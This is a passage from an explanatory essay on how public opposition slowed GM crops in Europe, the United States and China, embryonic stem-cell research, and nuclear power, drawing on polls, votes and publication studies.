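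A shop can have good reason to avoid GM ingredients even if most of its customers don't care about them. Suppose a chain has a million customers a week, makes £5 from each, and spends 2p per customer, or £20,000 a week, to avoid GM ingredients. It would lose the same amount if selling GM food sent 4,000 customers (0.4%) to a competitor. GM soya saved shops very little money and offered shoppers nothing they could taste or see, so few people would have changed shops to get it.

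EU labelling rules strengthened the incentive. From 1998, manufacturers had to label food that contained GM soya or maize, and most changed their recipes to avoid the label. After that, shoppers rarely had a labelled GM product to accept or refuse. The withdrawal is therefore much better evidence of what retailers feared than of what most people would have bought. When the marketing researcher John Knight and his colleagues later offered fruit labelled as GM at roadside stalls in five European countries, a substantial minority chose it if it was cheaper. In the 2005 Eurobarometer, by contrast, respondents did not find a lower price a convincing reason to buy GM food.

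The retailers removed most of the market for GM crops as human food, but a market for GM animal feed remained, because meat and milk from animals that eat it need no label. Spain's farmers could therefore keep planting GM maize, which they sell for feed.

### Thirty votes

A company that wanted to sell a GM crop in the EU applied to one member state, and if other countries objected, national governments voted. Larger countries had more votes. In 1999, approval required 62 of the 87 votes, so any group of countries with 26 could block it.

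On 24–25 June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, which had 30 votes between them, announced that they would prevent new authorisations until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients. Their declaration cited "the need to restore public and market confidence" (reproduced by the Danish parliament's European affairs committee in *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering*). Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999) reported that Jürgen Trittin, Germany's environment minister, described the result as a de facto moratorium, but one that the ministers could not legally call by that name.

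The blocking minority of five governments could not sustain the halt by itself. If ministers could not agree, the law let the European Commission, the EU's executive, approve a crop without them. The Commission had objected to the French plan for a suspension because it had "a clear legal obligation" to keep processing applications, according to BioWorld. But it did not approve any crop without the ministers' agreement, because it decided that overriding the five governments was not worth the trouble.

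Approvals stopped in 1998 and resumed in May 2004, when the Commission allowed imports of a GM sweetcorn. By then the EU had passed the labelling and tracing rules that the five governments had asked for. The halt never really ended for crops to be grown in Europe.

### A trade ruling that changed little

The United States, Canada and Argentina, which all export GM crops, complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. The European side categorically denied to the WTO's panel that a moratorium existed. In September 2006 the panel found that a general moratorium had been in place from June 1999 to August 2003 (WTO, 2006). The panel objected to undue delay in handling applications. It did not examine whether GM products were safe or whether the EU could require approval before sale, according to the summary *From 800 pages to 1* (2006).

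The panel also ruled against individual countries' bans on crops the EU had already approved, because none was based on a proper risk assessment, as InforMEA's summary records. The EU's own scientists had reached a similar view in 1999, when they found no new evidence to support Austria's ban on two types of maize, as Mann (1999) reported for Reuters. Neither judgement made much difference. In June 2005, ministers rejected all eight Commission proposals to lift restrictions in Austria, France, Germany, Greece and Luxembourg, as Times Higher Education's *GMOs* (2005) recounts. Canada and Argentina eventually settled their complaints.

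The American company Pioneer applied in 2001 to sell an insect-resistant maize called 1507 to European farmers, and the application was still undecided when ministers considered it in February 2014. Nineteen countries opposed it and five supported it, but under the weighted voting the opponents were too few to reject it formally. The law then called for the Commission to approve the maize, but it never did.

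A 2015 law gave governments a way out of this deadlock. A country can now ask, without giving a reason, to have its territory removed from a crop's authorisation. If the company does not object within 30 days, growing the crop there is banned. Seventeen countries and four regions soon used the law, and Monsanto, which owned MON 810, the only GM maize then grown in Europe, did not object. An Italian farmer who had to pay €50,000 in fines for planting MON 810 despite the ban challenged the law. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Member States may under certain conditions prohibit the cultivation of genetically modified* (2026) explains that judges upheld it in February 2026, partly because people can still import and buy products that contain the banned crop.

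Since 1998 the EU has approved one new GM crop for planting, a potato grown for industrial starch, but it has approved dozens for import.

### Why American farmers went ahead

By 2024, American farmers were planting GM varieties on 96% of their soya and cotton land and 94% of their maize land. Yet in a 2014 Pew survey, 57% of American adults thought GM food was generally unsafe to eat. In a 2016 University of Pennsylvania survey, only 22% accepted that scientists had found no health risk from eating it.

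Americans were still somewhat more favourable than Europeans. Gaskell and colleagues found that Americans saw GM food as much more beneficial and less risky than Europeans did. But Canadians had similar views to Europeans, and almost all of Canada's oilseed rape is GM, so opinion alone can't explain how widely a country grows GM crops.

Public opposition did not stop GM crops in the United States, partly because people seldom buy them as whole foods. Most American maize goes into animal feed, ethanol, syrup and starch, and most soya into feed and cooking oil. A shopper can refuse a GM tomato, but avoiding GM maize means checking the ingredients of many products, and federal law did not require GM labels until 2022. Campaigners tried to make labels compulsory through referendums. In California in 2012, early polls showed large majorities in favour, but the proposal lost with 48.6% of the vote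 after food and seed companies spent about $46 million campaigning against it.

Farmers, meanwhile, gained directly from genetically modified crops. They could spray a whole field with one weedkiller without harming the crop, which saved labour and made it easier to avoid ploughing. Insect-resistant maize and cotton needed less insecticide. Farmers choose seed every year, so each could choose the modified seed for a single season without a public decision.

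American regulators also approved the crops under existing laws. In 1986 the federal government decided it needed no special law for biotechnology, and in 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said it would treat most GM food like other food. American opponents had no equivalent of the vote among European ministers.

American companies behaved much like European ones where shoppers could identify a GM food. Monsanto began selling farmers an insect-resistant GM potato in 1996. Around 2000, McDonald's and the large makers of frozen chips and crisps told their suppliers that they didn't want it, and Monsanto withdrew it in 2001, although no regulator had come to oppose it.

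### China's long wait

China's government approved GM cotton in 1997. In 2008 it began a research programme worth more than 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) on GM crops and livestock. President Xi Jinping has urged scientists to "boldly research and innovate" in the field. But for many years the only other GM crop Chinese farmers could widely plant was papaya.

The public had become hostile in the meantime. In a 2016 survey of 2,063 people from every Chinese province, 11.9% supported GM food, 41.4% opposed it and 46.7% were neutral (Cui and Shoemaker, 2018, *Public perception of genetically-modified (GM) food*). Almost 14% agreed that GM technology might be American bioterrorism and that patriots should oppose it. Only 11.7% considered the agriculture ministry's safety assurances authoritative.

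These figures probably overstate opposition. Cui gave the questionnaire to people attending his own courses on investment and finance, and nearly three-quarters of them had been to college or graduate school. Among them, opposition rose with income, from 34% in the poorest group to 52% in the richest. A sample with more farmers and factory workers would probably have shown less opposition, though perhaps no more support.

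Other surveys found the same trend, which makes it more convincing than any single percentage. In one national series, the share of people who thought GM food was safe fell from 35% in 2002 to 13% in 2012. A series of food scandals, including the contaminated baby milk of 2008, is a more likely cause than the quarrel between the television host Cui Yongyuan and the science writer Fang Zhouzi, which *From Mind to Mouth* connects with the fall. The quarrel broke out in 2013, too late to have caused the fall, though it may have deepened the distrust.

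In 2009 China's agriculture ministry certified two kinds of GM rice and one of GM maize as safe, but it didn't let anyone sell the seed. China allowed GM soya imports throughout, as Europe did, and its imports grew steadily. *The Chinese public’s awareness and attitudes toward genetically modified foods* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) found that about 60% of the people surveyed did not know that they regularly bought GM products.

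The delay ended in 2023, about 14 years after the first maize certificate, when the ministry approved 37 varieties of GM maize and 14 of soya, and licensed 26 companies to produce or sell the seed. Trade disputes with the United States had made leaders more anxious about relying on imported soya, and Chinese seed companies now had competitive varieties of their own. There is no good evidence that the public had become more accepting of GM food beforehand. Officials seem to have deferred to public unease while waiting had few drawbacks, and stopped when food security became more urgent. They still began with crops that mostly feed animals, and the 2023 approvals included no rice or wheat.

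### Research leaves Europe

Europe's halt applied to sales, but research declined with it. Companies must test a new crop outdoors before selling it, and each trial needs official permission. Mitchell (2003), in *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*, reported that requests for field trials in the EU fell from 254 in 1998 to 61 in 2001 and about 33 in 2002. The United States received roughly 900 to 1,100 requests a year.

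Companies stopped the trials, which no law had banned, because they no longer expected to sell the crops. Of the private firms that the Commission's researchers questioned, 61% had cancelled GM research projects in the previous four years, according to CORDIS's *Sceptical public leads biotech companies to turn their backs on EU*. According to Times Higher Education's *Putting GM trials back on the table*, the researchers blamed unclear regulation and an uncertain market as well as low public acceptance. These causes are hard to separate, since the regulation was unclear largely because governments were responding to the public.

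The same researchers expected trials to surge once the new labelling rules were in place, but no lasting recovery followed. Testbiotech's *Field trials of plants derived from new genetic engineering* (2025) counts about 60 trials of gene-edited plants that EU countries have authorised since 2016, or around six a year. Testbiotech campaigns for strict rules on these plants but has no obvious reason to undercount the trials.

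In the best-known departure, the German chemical company BASF announced in January 2012 that it would move the headquarters of its plant-biotechnology business to Raleigh, North Carolina, and cut about 140 jobs in Europe. It said that most European consumers, farmers and politicians still did not accept the technology. BASF had applied in 1996 to sell its starch potato, Amflora, and did not get permission until 2010. A court annulled that permission in 2013.

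BASF continued much of its work in America and kept laboratories in Ghent and Berlin, so the world lost less research than Germany did. But the company stopped developing crops meant only for European farmers, including a blight-resistant potato. Those crops had no other market, so that work could not relocate.

Patents are a less reliable sign of harm from public opposition. Jacqueline Martin-Laffon, Marcel Kuntz and Agnès Ricroch found in 2019 that inventors in the United States and China had each filed several times as many patents on CRISPR, the main gene-editing tool, as inventors in Europe. China filed the most for agricultural uses. Europe also filed fewer for medical and general uses, which its public did not oppose, so something besides hostility to GM food must have limited its patenting.

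### Medicines

Countries where the public rejected GM food mostly accepted genetic engineering in medicine. Since the 1980s, drug companies have made insulin by putting human genes into bacteria or yeast, and the standard hepatitis B vaccine is made in a similar way. In the 2005 Eurobarometer, 80% of people with clear views supported gene therapy, which treats disease by modifying a patient's genes, and 42% supported GM food. Many supporters of gene therapy also considered it risky. In Cui and Shoemaker's survey, 46.8% of Chinese respondents supported GM medicines, about four times the share who supported GM food.

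George Gaskell, who led the Eurobarometer analysis, thought the difference was usefulness. In *Agricultural Biotech And Public Attitudes In The EU*, he called usefulness the "Achilles heel" of the first GM foods. Diabetics can see why insulin is useful to them, whereas weedkiller-resistant soya beans help farmers rather than shoppers.

Opposition also delayed some production of GM medicine. The German company Hoechst applied in 1984 to make GM insulin in Frankfurt, but objections from local residents and the Greens, followed by a court ruling, delayed production until 1998. German diabetics used imported GM insulin in the meantime, so the delay did not reduce its use.

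Philippe Busquin, the EU's research commissioner, warned in 2003 that Europe risked losing the benefits of the whole "life science revolution". Gaskell and colleagues thought it wrong to blame public opinion for Europe's technological gap with the United States, because Europeans in their surveys were about as optimistic as Americans about most technologies. That makes Busquin's warning look too broad, but the cancelled trials support it for GM crops, which Gaskell and colleagues list as an exception.

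### Foreign buyers

Public opposition in one country can also slow a technology in another. Monsanto spent several years developing wheat that could survive its weedkiller Roundup, and by 2004 it was seeking approval in the United States and Canada. Both countries export much of their wheat. Millers in Japan and Europe warned that they would not buy GM wheat, and might refuse all North American wheat if they could not be sure it was GM-free. Many American and Canadian farmers therefore opposed the product, although they already grew GM soya or oilseed rape. Monsanto shelved the wheat in May 2004.

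Monsanto also pointed out that farmers were planting less spring wheat, so demand for its GM wheat might have been low anyway. But foreign buyers have kept their influence. When Argentina approved a drought-tolerant GM wheat in 2020, it made planting conditional on Brazil, its largest customer, agreeing to import the flour. Brazil agreed in 2021. American regulators cleared the same wheat for planting in 2024, twenty years after Monsanto gave up on its own.

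Wheat was more exposed to public opposition than soya or maize because people eat it directly, as bread and noodles. European buyers accepted GM soya as animal feed, so American farmers could plant it without losing the whole market. Poor countries had less freedom to accept GM crops. During a food shortage in 2002, Zambia refused American maize partly because it feared that GM grain would get into its own fields and endanger exports to Europe.

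### Who gained from the restrictions?

In 2009 the economists Gregory Graff, Gal Hochman and David Zilberman argued that consumer fear had shaped Europe's policy less than the interests of companies and farmers had. European firms such as Bayer, BASF and Syngenta sold a large share of the world's pesticides, while the American company Monsanto led in GM seed. An insect-resistant crop reduces sales of insecticide, and a crop that tolerates Monsanto's herbicide Roundup moves sales from other herbicides to Roundup. European farmers also had reasons to like restrictions, which could keep out cheaper competitors and let them sell their own produce as GM-free. On the economists' account, European politicians could easily please worried voters because no powerful domestic industry opposed restrictions.

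The theory explains some things that public opinion does not. Canadians worried about GM food as much as Europeans did, but Canada's farmers exported oilseed rape and wanted the new seed. The theory also fits Europe's treatment of animal feed, since livestock farmers there depended on imported soya and governments never cut off the supply.

It is less convincing about the companies. Zeneca, a British firm that later became part of Syngenta, made the GM tomatoes for the paste. BASF pursued Amflora for 14 years. European companies kept applying for approvals, which suggests they did not want the system to fail, although they may have lobbied less hard than they would have if they had had more to lose.

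The timing also supports the public-opinion explanation. Between 1996 and 1999, companies' and farmers' interests changed little, but public support for GM food collapsed and supermarkets and governments changed their positions. Switzerland is a rare direct test because it is home to the seed company Syngenta and its voters can overrule its politicians. In November 2005, they approved a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops with 55.7% of the vote, against the advice of the government and parliament. Parliament has extended it several times since.

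Public opinion probably explains why Europe's halt to genetically modified crops began when it did. Economic interests help explain why the halt has lasted so long, and why Canada didn't have one even though its public was similarly worried.

### Gene editing

The EU is now relaxing its rules for some gene-edited plants. Gene editing can make small changes to a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that the law on GM organisms covered edited plants too. On 17 June 2026, after three years of negotiation, the EU adopted a separate regulation for them. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls it the most radical change to the EU's GM rules in three decades.

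Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have verified that a plant qualifies, breeders can sell it much like any other. Category 2 covers plants with larger changes, which still need a risk assessment and authorisation. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* reports that, at parliament's insistence, category 1 excludes plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or kill insects. Those traits made GM crops popular with American farmers.

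The regulation passed narrowly. When ministers voted in April 2026, Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia opposed it, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained, according to the Council of the European Union (2026). Abstaining has the same effect as voting against. These nine countries have about 34% of the EU's population, and a little over 35% would have blocked the law. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, which had stopped approvals in 1999, were not among the nine.

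Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, announced in September that his country would challenge the regulation in court (TASR, *PM Fico*). The case relies on the 2018 ruling, according to SAFE (2026), a consumer group that supports the challenge. The European Commission is drafting the detailed procedures that breeders will have to follow. The new rules apply from 17 July 2028, and the Commission notes that edited plants remain subject to the old ones until then.

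## Why was stem-cell research restricted where most people supported it?

The American government limited its funding of research on embryonic stem cells from 2001 to 2009, although most Americans considered the research morally acceptable. The limits lasted mainly because President George W. Bush objected to destroying embryos, and his opponents in Congress never had the two-thirds majority they needed to override his vetoes. American research fell behind for a few years, then largely recovered as scientists found other funding.

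Embryonic stem cells are unspecialised cells that can develop into almost any tissue in the body. Doctors hope to use them to replace cells that patients have lost, such as insulin-producing cells in diabetes. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Scientists take them from the inside of a week-old embryo, usually one left over from fertility treatment, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) explains. The cells can then multiply indefinitely as a "line" that laboratories share. Taking them destroys the embryo, so people who believe that human life deserves full protection from conception object to making new lines, whatever the medical benefit.

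### A popular compromise

Since 1995 Congress had forbidden federal spending on research that creates or destroys embryos. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) recounts that the Clinton administration decided it could still fund research on stem-cell lines that others had made, and invited applications. Bush took office before any scientist had received a grant.

On 9 August 2001 Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on human embryonic stem-cell lines that already existed, but not on lines made afterwards. He left private and state funding alone. Many scientists saw this as a restriction because they had expected more under Clinton, but the policy also led to the first federal grants for research on these cells.

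The White House counted more than 60 existing stem-cell lines, but figures in *An international gap in human ES cell research* (Owen-Smith and McCormick, 2006) imply that only 22 were both approved and available a few years later. Most of the existing lines had also grown alongside mouse cells, which made them much less useful for treating patients.

Bush's compromise seems to have started with majority support and lost it while he was in office. Gallup's *Stem Cell Research*, a collection of its polls, reports that 60% of Americans approved of his decision in the days after he announced it and 34% disapproved. In 2002, only 43% told Pew Research Center that they favoured federal funding for stem cell research. But by 2004, 55% wanted to relax or remove the limits, and by April 2007, 60% did.

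Even then, whether a majority supported more funding depended on the question asked. In May 2005, when Gallup found 53% in favour of looser limits, CBS News (2005) found only 37% in favour of extending funding to more lines. USCCB's *Stem Cell Research Study 2010* (2010), a poll for the country's Catholic bishops, found 47% opposed to the funding and 38% in favour, using a question that mentioned the destruction of "live embryos" and the use of "your federal tax dollars". Support for the research itself was steadier. Every year since 2002, Gallup has found that more people call it morally acceptable than morally wrong.

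### Two vetoes

In July 2006 the Senate voted 63–37 for a bill to fund research on newer stem-cell lines, which the House had already passed. Bush vetoed it, saying it crossed a moral boundary, the Women's Congressional Policy Institute reported. The House then voted 235–193 to override him, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Acts Which Failed to Become Laws* (2007). That was 51 votes short of the required two-thirds.

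Congress passed a similar bill the next year. In April 2007, 64% of Americans told Gallup (2007) that Bush should not veto it, and 31% said he should. He vetoed it in June. "I will not allow our Nation to cross this moral line," he wrote in the White House's *Message to the Senate of the United States* (2007).

Opponents of the research held their views more firmly than supporters did. In Pew's 2002 survey, 23% of people who put protecting embryos first could imagine changing their minds, compared with 46% of those who put research first. Opposition was strongest among highly committed white evangelical Protestants, who opposed federal funding by 58% to 19% and were an important group for Bush's party.

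Supporters had less reason than opponents to vote on the issue. Gallup's *Stem Cell Veto Contrary to Public Opinion* reports that only a third of Americans knew someone they thought could benefit from the treatments. In May 2005, just 12% were following the funding debate very closely.

Bush's own convictions, and the rule that lets just over a third of either chamber sustain a veto, seem to have done at least as much to keep stem-cell research restricted as pressure from an intense minority of opponents. In a 2005 survey by Virginia Commonwealth University, 27% of Americans were strongly in favour of the research and only 18% were strongly against it. Republicans were divided over the 2007 veto, with 50% wanting it and 44% opposing it, so Bush could probably have signed the bill without losing most of his party.

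The limits also ended without a rise in support for loosening them. The share of Americans who wanted looser limits fell from 60% in April 2007 to 52% in February 2009, yet Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13505* (2009) lifted the limits two months after he took office. John McCain, the Republican he had defeated, had voted for the 2006 bill, so the limits might well have ended whoever won. As UNMC, the University of Nebraska's medical centre, notes, federal money still could not pay for creating or destroying embryos. Scientists therefore needed other funds to make new stem-cell lines.

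When California's voters could decide directly, they funded the research. In November 2004, on the day Bush won re-election, 59% approved $3 billion for stem cell research and a state agency, CIRM, to distribute it, according to the agency's own account, *Our History*. In 2020, only 51% approved another $5.5 billion (Ballotpedia's *California Stem Cell Research Institute Bond Initiative (2020)*).

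### How far American research fell behind

Owen-Smith and McCormick found 132 papers, published between November 1998 and the end of 2004, that reported work with human embryonic stem cells. From 2002, American teams published clearly fewer papers than foreign ones. Among the papers from 2002 to 2004 that they rated by journal, 32 came from American teams, 53 from foreign teams and 23 from international collaborations. The American papers tended to appear in more prominent journals. American institutions kept entering the field. Of the 50 institutions that published their first such paper in 2004, 21 were American.

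The gap might have existed even without the limits, so Furman and colleagues used a comparison group. They took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells published before the policy and counted how many papers by American authors and by foreign authors cited them each year. They did the same for papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Both fields grew out of breakthroughs that American scientists published in 1998, but Bush's policy affected only stem-cell research.

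Suppose that, after 2001, foreign follow-on papers doubled in both fields. If American follow-on papers doubled in RNA interference but stayed level in stem cells, the estimated effect would be a 50% fall in American stem-cell papers relative to what one would expect, even though their number had not fallen.

By this measure, American follow-on work was below the expected level by about 51% in 2001, 59% in 2002–2003 and 29% in 2004–2007. By 2007 it was no longer measurably below that level.

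The 2001 figure is hard to attribute to the policy itself, because Bush announced it in August and research takes at least six months to appear in print. Furman and colleagues think uncertainty after the 2000 election had already discouraged scientists. That could explain some of the fall, but papers from early 2001 mostly came from projects that began before the election. Something else, such as unusually quick progress abroad, may have widened the gap and could also have inflated the later estimates.

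*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) examined 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010 and found that the restrictions had no significant overall effect on American research. American scientists contributed to 34% of these papers, the same share as in RNA interference and slightly more than in other stem cell research.

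The two results are compatible. Vakili and colleagues also found an early lag, but only 42 of the papers they counted came from the first five years, so the years after the recovery dominate the total. They also cite Moon and Cho, who found that the American share of papers on making new stem-cell lines did fall. The policy targeted this work, but it accounted for less than a tenth of the field.

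The recovery may not have lasted. *The race is on*, a later study, found that between 2008 and 2010 American authors' publication rate was slowing compared with other authors' rate. By then more countries had entered the field, which would have reduced the American lead even without the earlier limits.

### Finding other money

The limits did the most harm to less prestigious universities. Furman and colleagues estimate that, across the whole period, follow-on work fell by about 33% at the top 25 American universities and 46% at other American institutions. The top universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while the others recovered only partly.

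Rich universities could raise private money. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004, and donors had given it about $50 million by 2006. For comparison, the federal government spent about $24 million on research with human embryonic stem cells in 2005. Nationally, private spending probably about matched federal spending in the years after the announcement, although nobody kept a reliable total.

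Scientists with federal grants could use private money to study newer stem-cell lines, but they had to keep that work physically separate from their federally funded research, which could mean a second laboratory with its own staff and equipment. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego told The Scientist (*Bush and Science at Loggerheads*) that he was limiting his work in the field because it took time and resources from other projects.

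State money can't have started the recovery, which began before New Jersey became the first state to fund projects in December 2005. Lawsuits also held up California's programme. But state money probably sustained the recovery. States provided $250 million in 2007, according to Vakili and colleagues. From about that year, publications rose sharply in the states that had started funding early and fell in those that never did.

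Americans also worked with scientists abroad. Almost 30% of American scientists' papers on human embryonic stem cells had foreign co-authors, who disproportionately came from countries with looser rules. These joint papers fell below the expected level only in 2001, while papers by Americans alone did much worse. Some foreign governments saw an opportunity. In interviews that Vakili and colleagues cite, people working in the field in China, India and Brazil said that American reluctance had given their countries a chance to compete.

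### Bans, licences and a national hero

Countries with stricter rules fell further behind than the United States did. The table gives selected countries' shares of the world's papers from 1999 to 2010 (from 1998 for RNA interference), as Vakili and colleagues counted them.

| Country | Rules | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal funding limits | 34% | 29% | 34% |
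| United Kingdom | Flexible | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| China | Flexible | 6% | 11% | 13% |
| South Korea | Flexible | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Germany | Constrained | 4% | 8% | 7% |
| Japan | Constrained | 4% | 9% | 10% |
| Italy | Constrained | 1% | 4% | 2% |

Germany, Japan and Italy all did much less in this field than their strength in the other two would suggest. But loose rules alone were not enough, since China's share was also lower than in the other fields.

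Germany had banned the destruction of embryos for research since 1991. A 2002 law also banned imports of embryonic stem cells, except for important research on lines that existed before 1 January 2002. Scientists who broke the 2002 law risked up to three years in prison. In 2008, after researchers complained that the permitted lines were out of date, parliament moved the cut-off to 1 May 2007 by 346 votes to 228. The change gave researchers newer lines without encouraging anyone to destroy more embryos for German use.

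Surveys in the 2000s generally found Germans more doubtful about embryo research than most other Europeans, so Germany's law was probably closer to public opinion than Bush's vetoes were. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Opinions about scientific advances blur party-political lines* (2014) also attributes the strict rules in Germany and Canada partly to public concerns that don't follow the usual left-right divide.

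British law has allowed licensed research on embryos up to 14 days old since 1990, and Parliament extended it to stem cell research in early 2001. A public regulator has to approve each project. Polls generally found that most British people accepted embryo research aimed at serious diseases, so policy matched majority opinion.

In 2004, Italy banned research that destroys embryos. Opponents of the law forced a referendum in June 2005, and about 88% of those who voted wanted to lift the limits on research. But the limits stayed because only about 26% of the electorate voted, and the result needed a turnout of at least half to count. Catholic leaders had urged people to stay at home.

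Not all the abstainers supported the law. No Italian referendum had reached the required turnout since 1995, so many people would have stayed at home even if the Church had not advised it. Because of the quorum, their absence still helped the opponents of research, much as a quorum later kept a nuclear plant closed in Taiwan.

The South Korean public was enthusiastic about stem-cell research. Hwang Woo-suk, a scientist in Seoul, became a national hero after he reported in 2004 and 2005 that he had made stem cells from cloned human embryos. When a television programme questioned his work in late 2005, viewers were so angry that its advertisers withdrew, and hundreds of women offered to donate eggs for his research. He had faked the results, and the journal Science retracted both papers in January 2006. The government then took away his licence and did not let another team clone human embryos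 until 2009. Public enthusiasm helped bring money and people into the field, but it also made the fraud harder to expose.

### A substitute for embryos

In August 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University reported that they had turned mouse skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells. They chose 24 genes that seemed important in embryonic stem cells, put them all into skin cells, then removed them one at a time and found that four were enough. In November 2007 Yamanaka's team did the same with human cells, as did Thomson's team in Wisconsin.

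Scientists call the results induced pluripotent stem cells. Making them doesn't destroy an embryo, and doctors could make them from a patient's own skin, which should reduce the risk that the patient's immune system rejects them.

People soon disagreed about whether Bush deserved some of the credit. The columnist Charles Krauthammer argued that the discovery had vindicated Bush. Thomson and Alan Leshner, who led the American Association for the Advancement of Science, replied that the discovery had come despite the restrictions and depended on earlier research with embryonic cells.

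The timing supports Thomson and Leshner on American policy. In Japan, Yamanaka began looking for a substitute for embryonic stem cells around 2000, before Bush announced his limits. Bush praised reprogramming in his veto message of June 2007 and ordered his officials to support alternatives the same day, but the human results appeared five months later, too soon for that order to have produced them. Both teams also relied on earlier embryonic research to decide which genes to try and how to grow the cells.

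Moral objections may still have helped lead scientists to an alternative to embryonic cells. Yamanaka told the New York Times in 2007 that seeing an embryo at a friend's fertility clinic had made him think of his daughters and want to find another way. Japan's slow approval process for work on human embryonic cells also gave scientists there a practical reason to avoid them. But cells matched to each patient were attractive for medical reasons too, so somebody would probably have pursued them even if nobody had objected to using embryos.

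Induced cells have not fully replaced embryonic ones. Some experimental treatments for diabetes and Parkinson's disease still start from embryonic cells, and laboratories use them as a standard for judging induced cells. In January 2026, however, NIH (2026), the main American funder of medical research, asked for comments on whether induced cells and other methods could replace embryonic cells, and paused its approval of new embryonic lines during the review. The International Society for Stem Cell Research objected that the pause could jeopardise treatments and stall decades of work, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause* (2026). In a Gallup poll in May, 59% of Americans considered research with embryonic stem cells morally acceptable and 29% considered it wrong.

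## What turned public opposition into delay in the three cases?

Opposition slowed nuclear power, GM crops and stem-cell research when opponents could reach someone who had the power to refuse and little to lose by refusing. The number of people opposed was a poor predictor of delay. Some hostile publics caused no delay, and American stem-cell research fell behind even though most Americans approved of it.

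The table compares policies in seven countries and the EU. For nuclear power, opinion is the average margin in polls from about 1978 to 1984 (for Austria, the margin in the 1978 referendum), and salience is the strength of protest on an eight-point scale. Both measures come from Kolb. Pollsters seldom measured salience for the other technologies, so their salience entries are rough judgements.

| Case | Opinion | Salience | How opposition acted | What slowed | For how long | Best rival explanation |
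|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, France | 14 points in favour | Protest 8 of 8 | Found almost no opening | Almost nothing | – | – |
| Nuclear, Belgium | 9 points against | Protest 1 of 8 | Hardly organised | Nothing before 1986 | – | – |
| Nuclear, West Germany | 4 points in favour | Protest 8 of 8 | Courts, state governments | Building | Five years without new construction licences | Slower growth in demand |
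| Nuclear, United States | 1 point against | Protest 7 of 8 | Regulators, courts | Building | About 30 years without a new start | Surplus capacity, high interest rates |
| Nuclear, Denmark | 16 points against | Protest 5 of 8 | Government, parliament | First use | Permanently | Other fuels were available |
| Nuclear, Austria | 1 point against | Protest 4 of 8 | Referendum | Use of a finished plant | Permanently | Votes against the chancellor |
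| GM crops, EU | 34% support in the blocking countries, 1999 | High | Supermarkets, five governments | Planting, imports, field trials | Six years for imports, longer for planting | Interests of farmers and pesticide makers |
| GM crops, United States | 57% thought GM food unsafe, 2014 | Low | Food companies refused some crops | Potatoes, wheat | – | – |
| GM crops, China | 12% in favour, 41% against, 2016 | High online | Ministry withheld permission | Planting of food crops | About 14 years for maize | Chinese seed firms needed time to catch up |
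| Stem cells, United States | 60% wanted looser limits, 2007 | Low | Control of grants, presidential veto | Research | Eight years of limits, about six of measurable lag | Faster progress abroad |

### Similar opinions, different results

Belgians and West Germans were about equally hostile to nuclear power in 1978. By Kolb's count, West Germany had lost 34% of its planned reactors by the time of the Chernobyl accident, while Belgium had lost none. The Swiss were slightly in favour of nuclear power on average, yet Switzerland lost 44%.

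GM crops show a similar mismatch between opinion and planting. Pew Research Center's *Many publics around world doubt safety of genetically modified foods* (2020) reports that across 20 places, a median of 48% of people thought GM food unsafe and 13% thought it safe. Spain's figures were almost identical, at 47% and 13%, yet Spanish farmers grow most of the EU's GM maize. In India 58% thought GM food unsafe, but nearly all the country's cotton is GM.

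Opponents mostly slowed building and use. They directly slowed research only in the stem-cell case, through control of grants. In Europe, GM research shrank because companies no longer expected to sell the crops. In China, it kept growing because the government paid for it. MIT Technology Review's *China's GMO Stockpile* (2014) reported that 378 Chinese groups were working on GM crops, although farmers there could plant hardly any of those crops.

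### Somewhere to refuse

Opponents of a technology can occupy its site if it has one, or refuse to buy it if it is sold in shops. In early 1975 a few hundred people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in south-west Germany. Police removed them, but days later several thousand came back and stayed for most of the year, until the builder and the state government agreed to suspend work. But having a site to occupy is not enough. In 1977 at least 40,000 people protested at Creys-Malville in France, where the government was building the Superphénix reactor, and the government still finished it. Nor is a site or a product necessary, since opposition also delayed stem-cell research, which had no conspicuous site and nothing on sale.

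A veto point helps opponents only if its holder is willing to use it. German judges rejected challenges to reactors while the main parties agreed about nuclear power. After that agreement broke down in the mid-1970s, some judges began to side with opponents. In the Brokdorf reactor case, the court asked how it was supposed to determine the public interest when politicians contradicted each other. French judges had fewer legal grounds for stopping a reactor, because France had no nuclear energy law that set out safety principles, and opponents could challenge little except procedure.

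Danish opponents of nuclear power won even though they had few formal ways to block it. Kolb rates Denmark's institutions as fairly closed. In August 1976, after seeing in polls how unpopular nuclear power was, prime minister Anker Jørgensen said that Denmark would introduce it only with broad public support. He gave up very little by saying this, because no utility had started building a reactor.

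Public funding gives power to whoever controls the budget, who may support or oppose the technology. American stem-cell research depended on public money, which made it vulnerable to one president's objections. In France and China, public money protected a technology from its opponents. A state-owned utility built France's reactors, and the Chinese government kept funding GM research through years of public hostility.

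### The cost of refusing

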